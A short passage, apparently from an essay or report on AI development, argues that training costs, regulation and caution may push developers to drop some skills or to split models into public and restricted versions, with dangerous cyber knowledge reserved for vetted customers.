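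Developers' choices affect what models are good at, as Claude's strength in agentic coding suggests. Epoch AI quotes the technology writer Steve Newman, who asked how far developers can get by putting an enormous number of things into training. If developers have to pay for each skill separately, they would train fewer skills when money was tight, and would probably first drop those that customers paid least for. Those are unlikely to include understanding what a customer wants, but might include long-term political strategy.

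Regulation and caution could also push developers towards separate models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their strongest cyber versions for vetted customers (Futurum Group, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). So far, the public versions mostly have the same knowledge, but refusals and monitoring limit access to it. A developer that stopped trusting those safeguards could use the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested to remove dangerous subjects from its public model, and sell them only in a restricted one. The public model would then have less technical competence than the restricted one but the same strategic competence.
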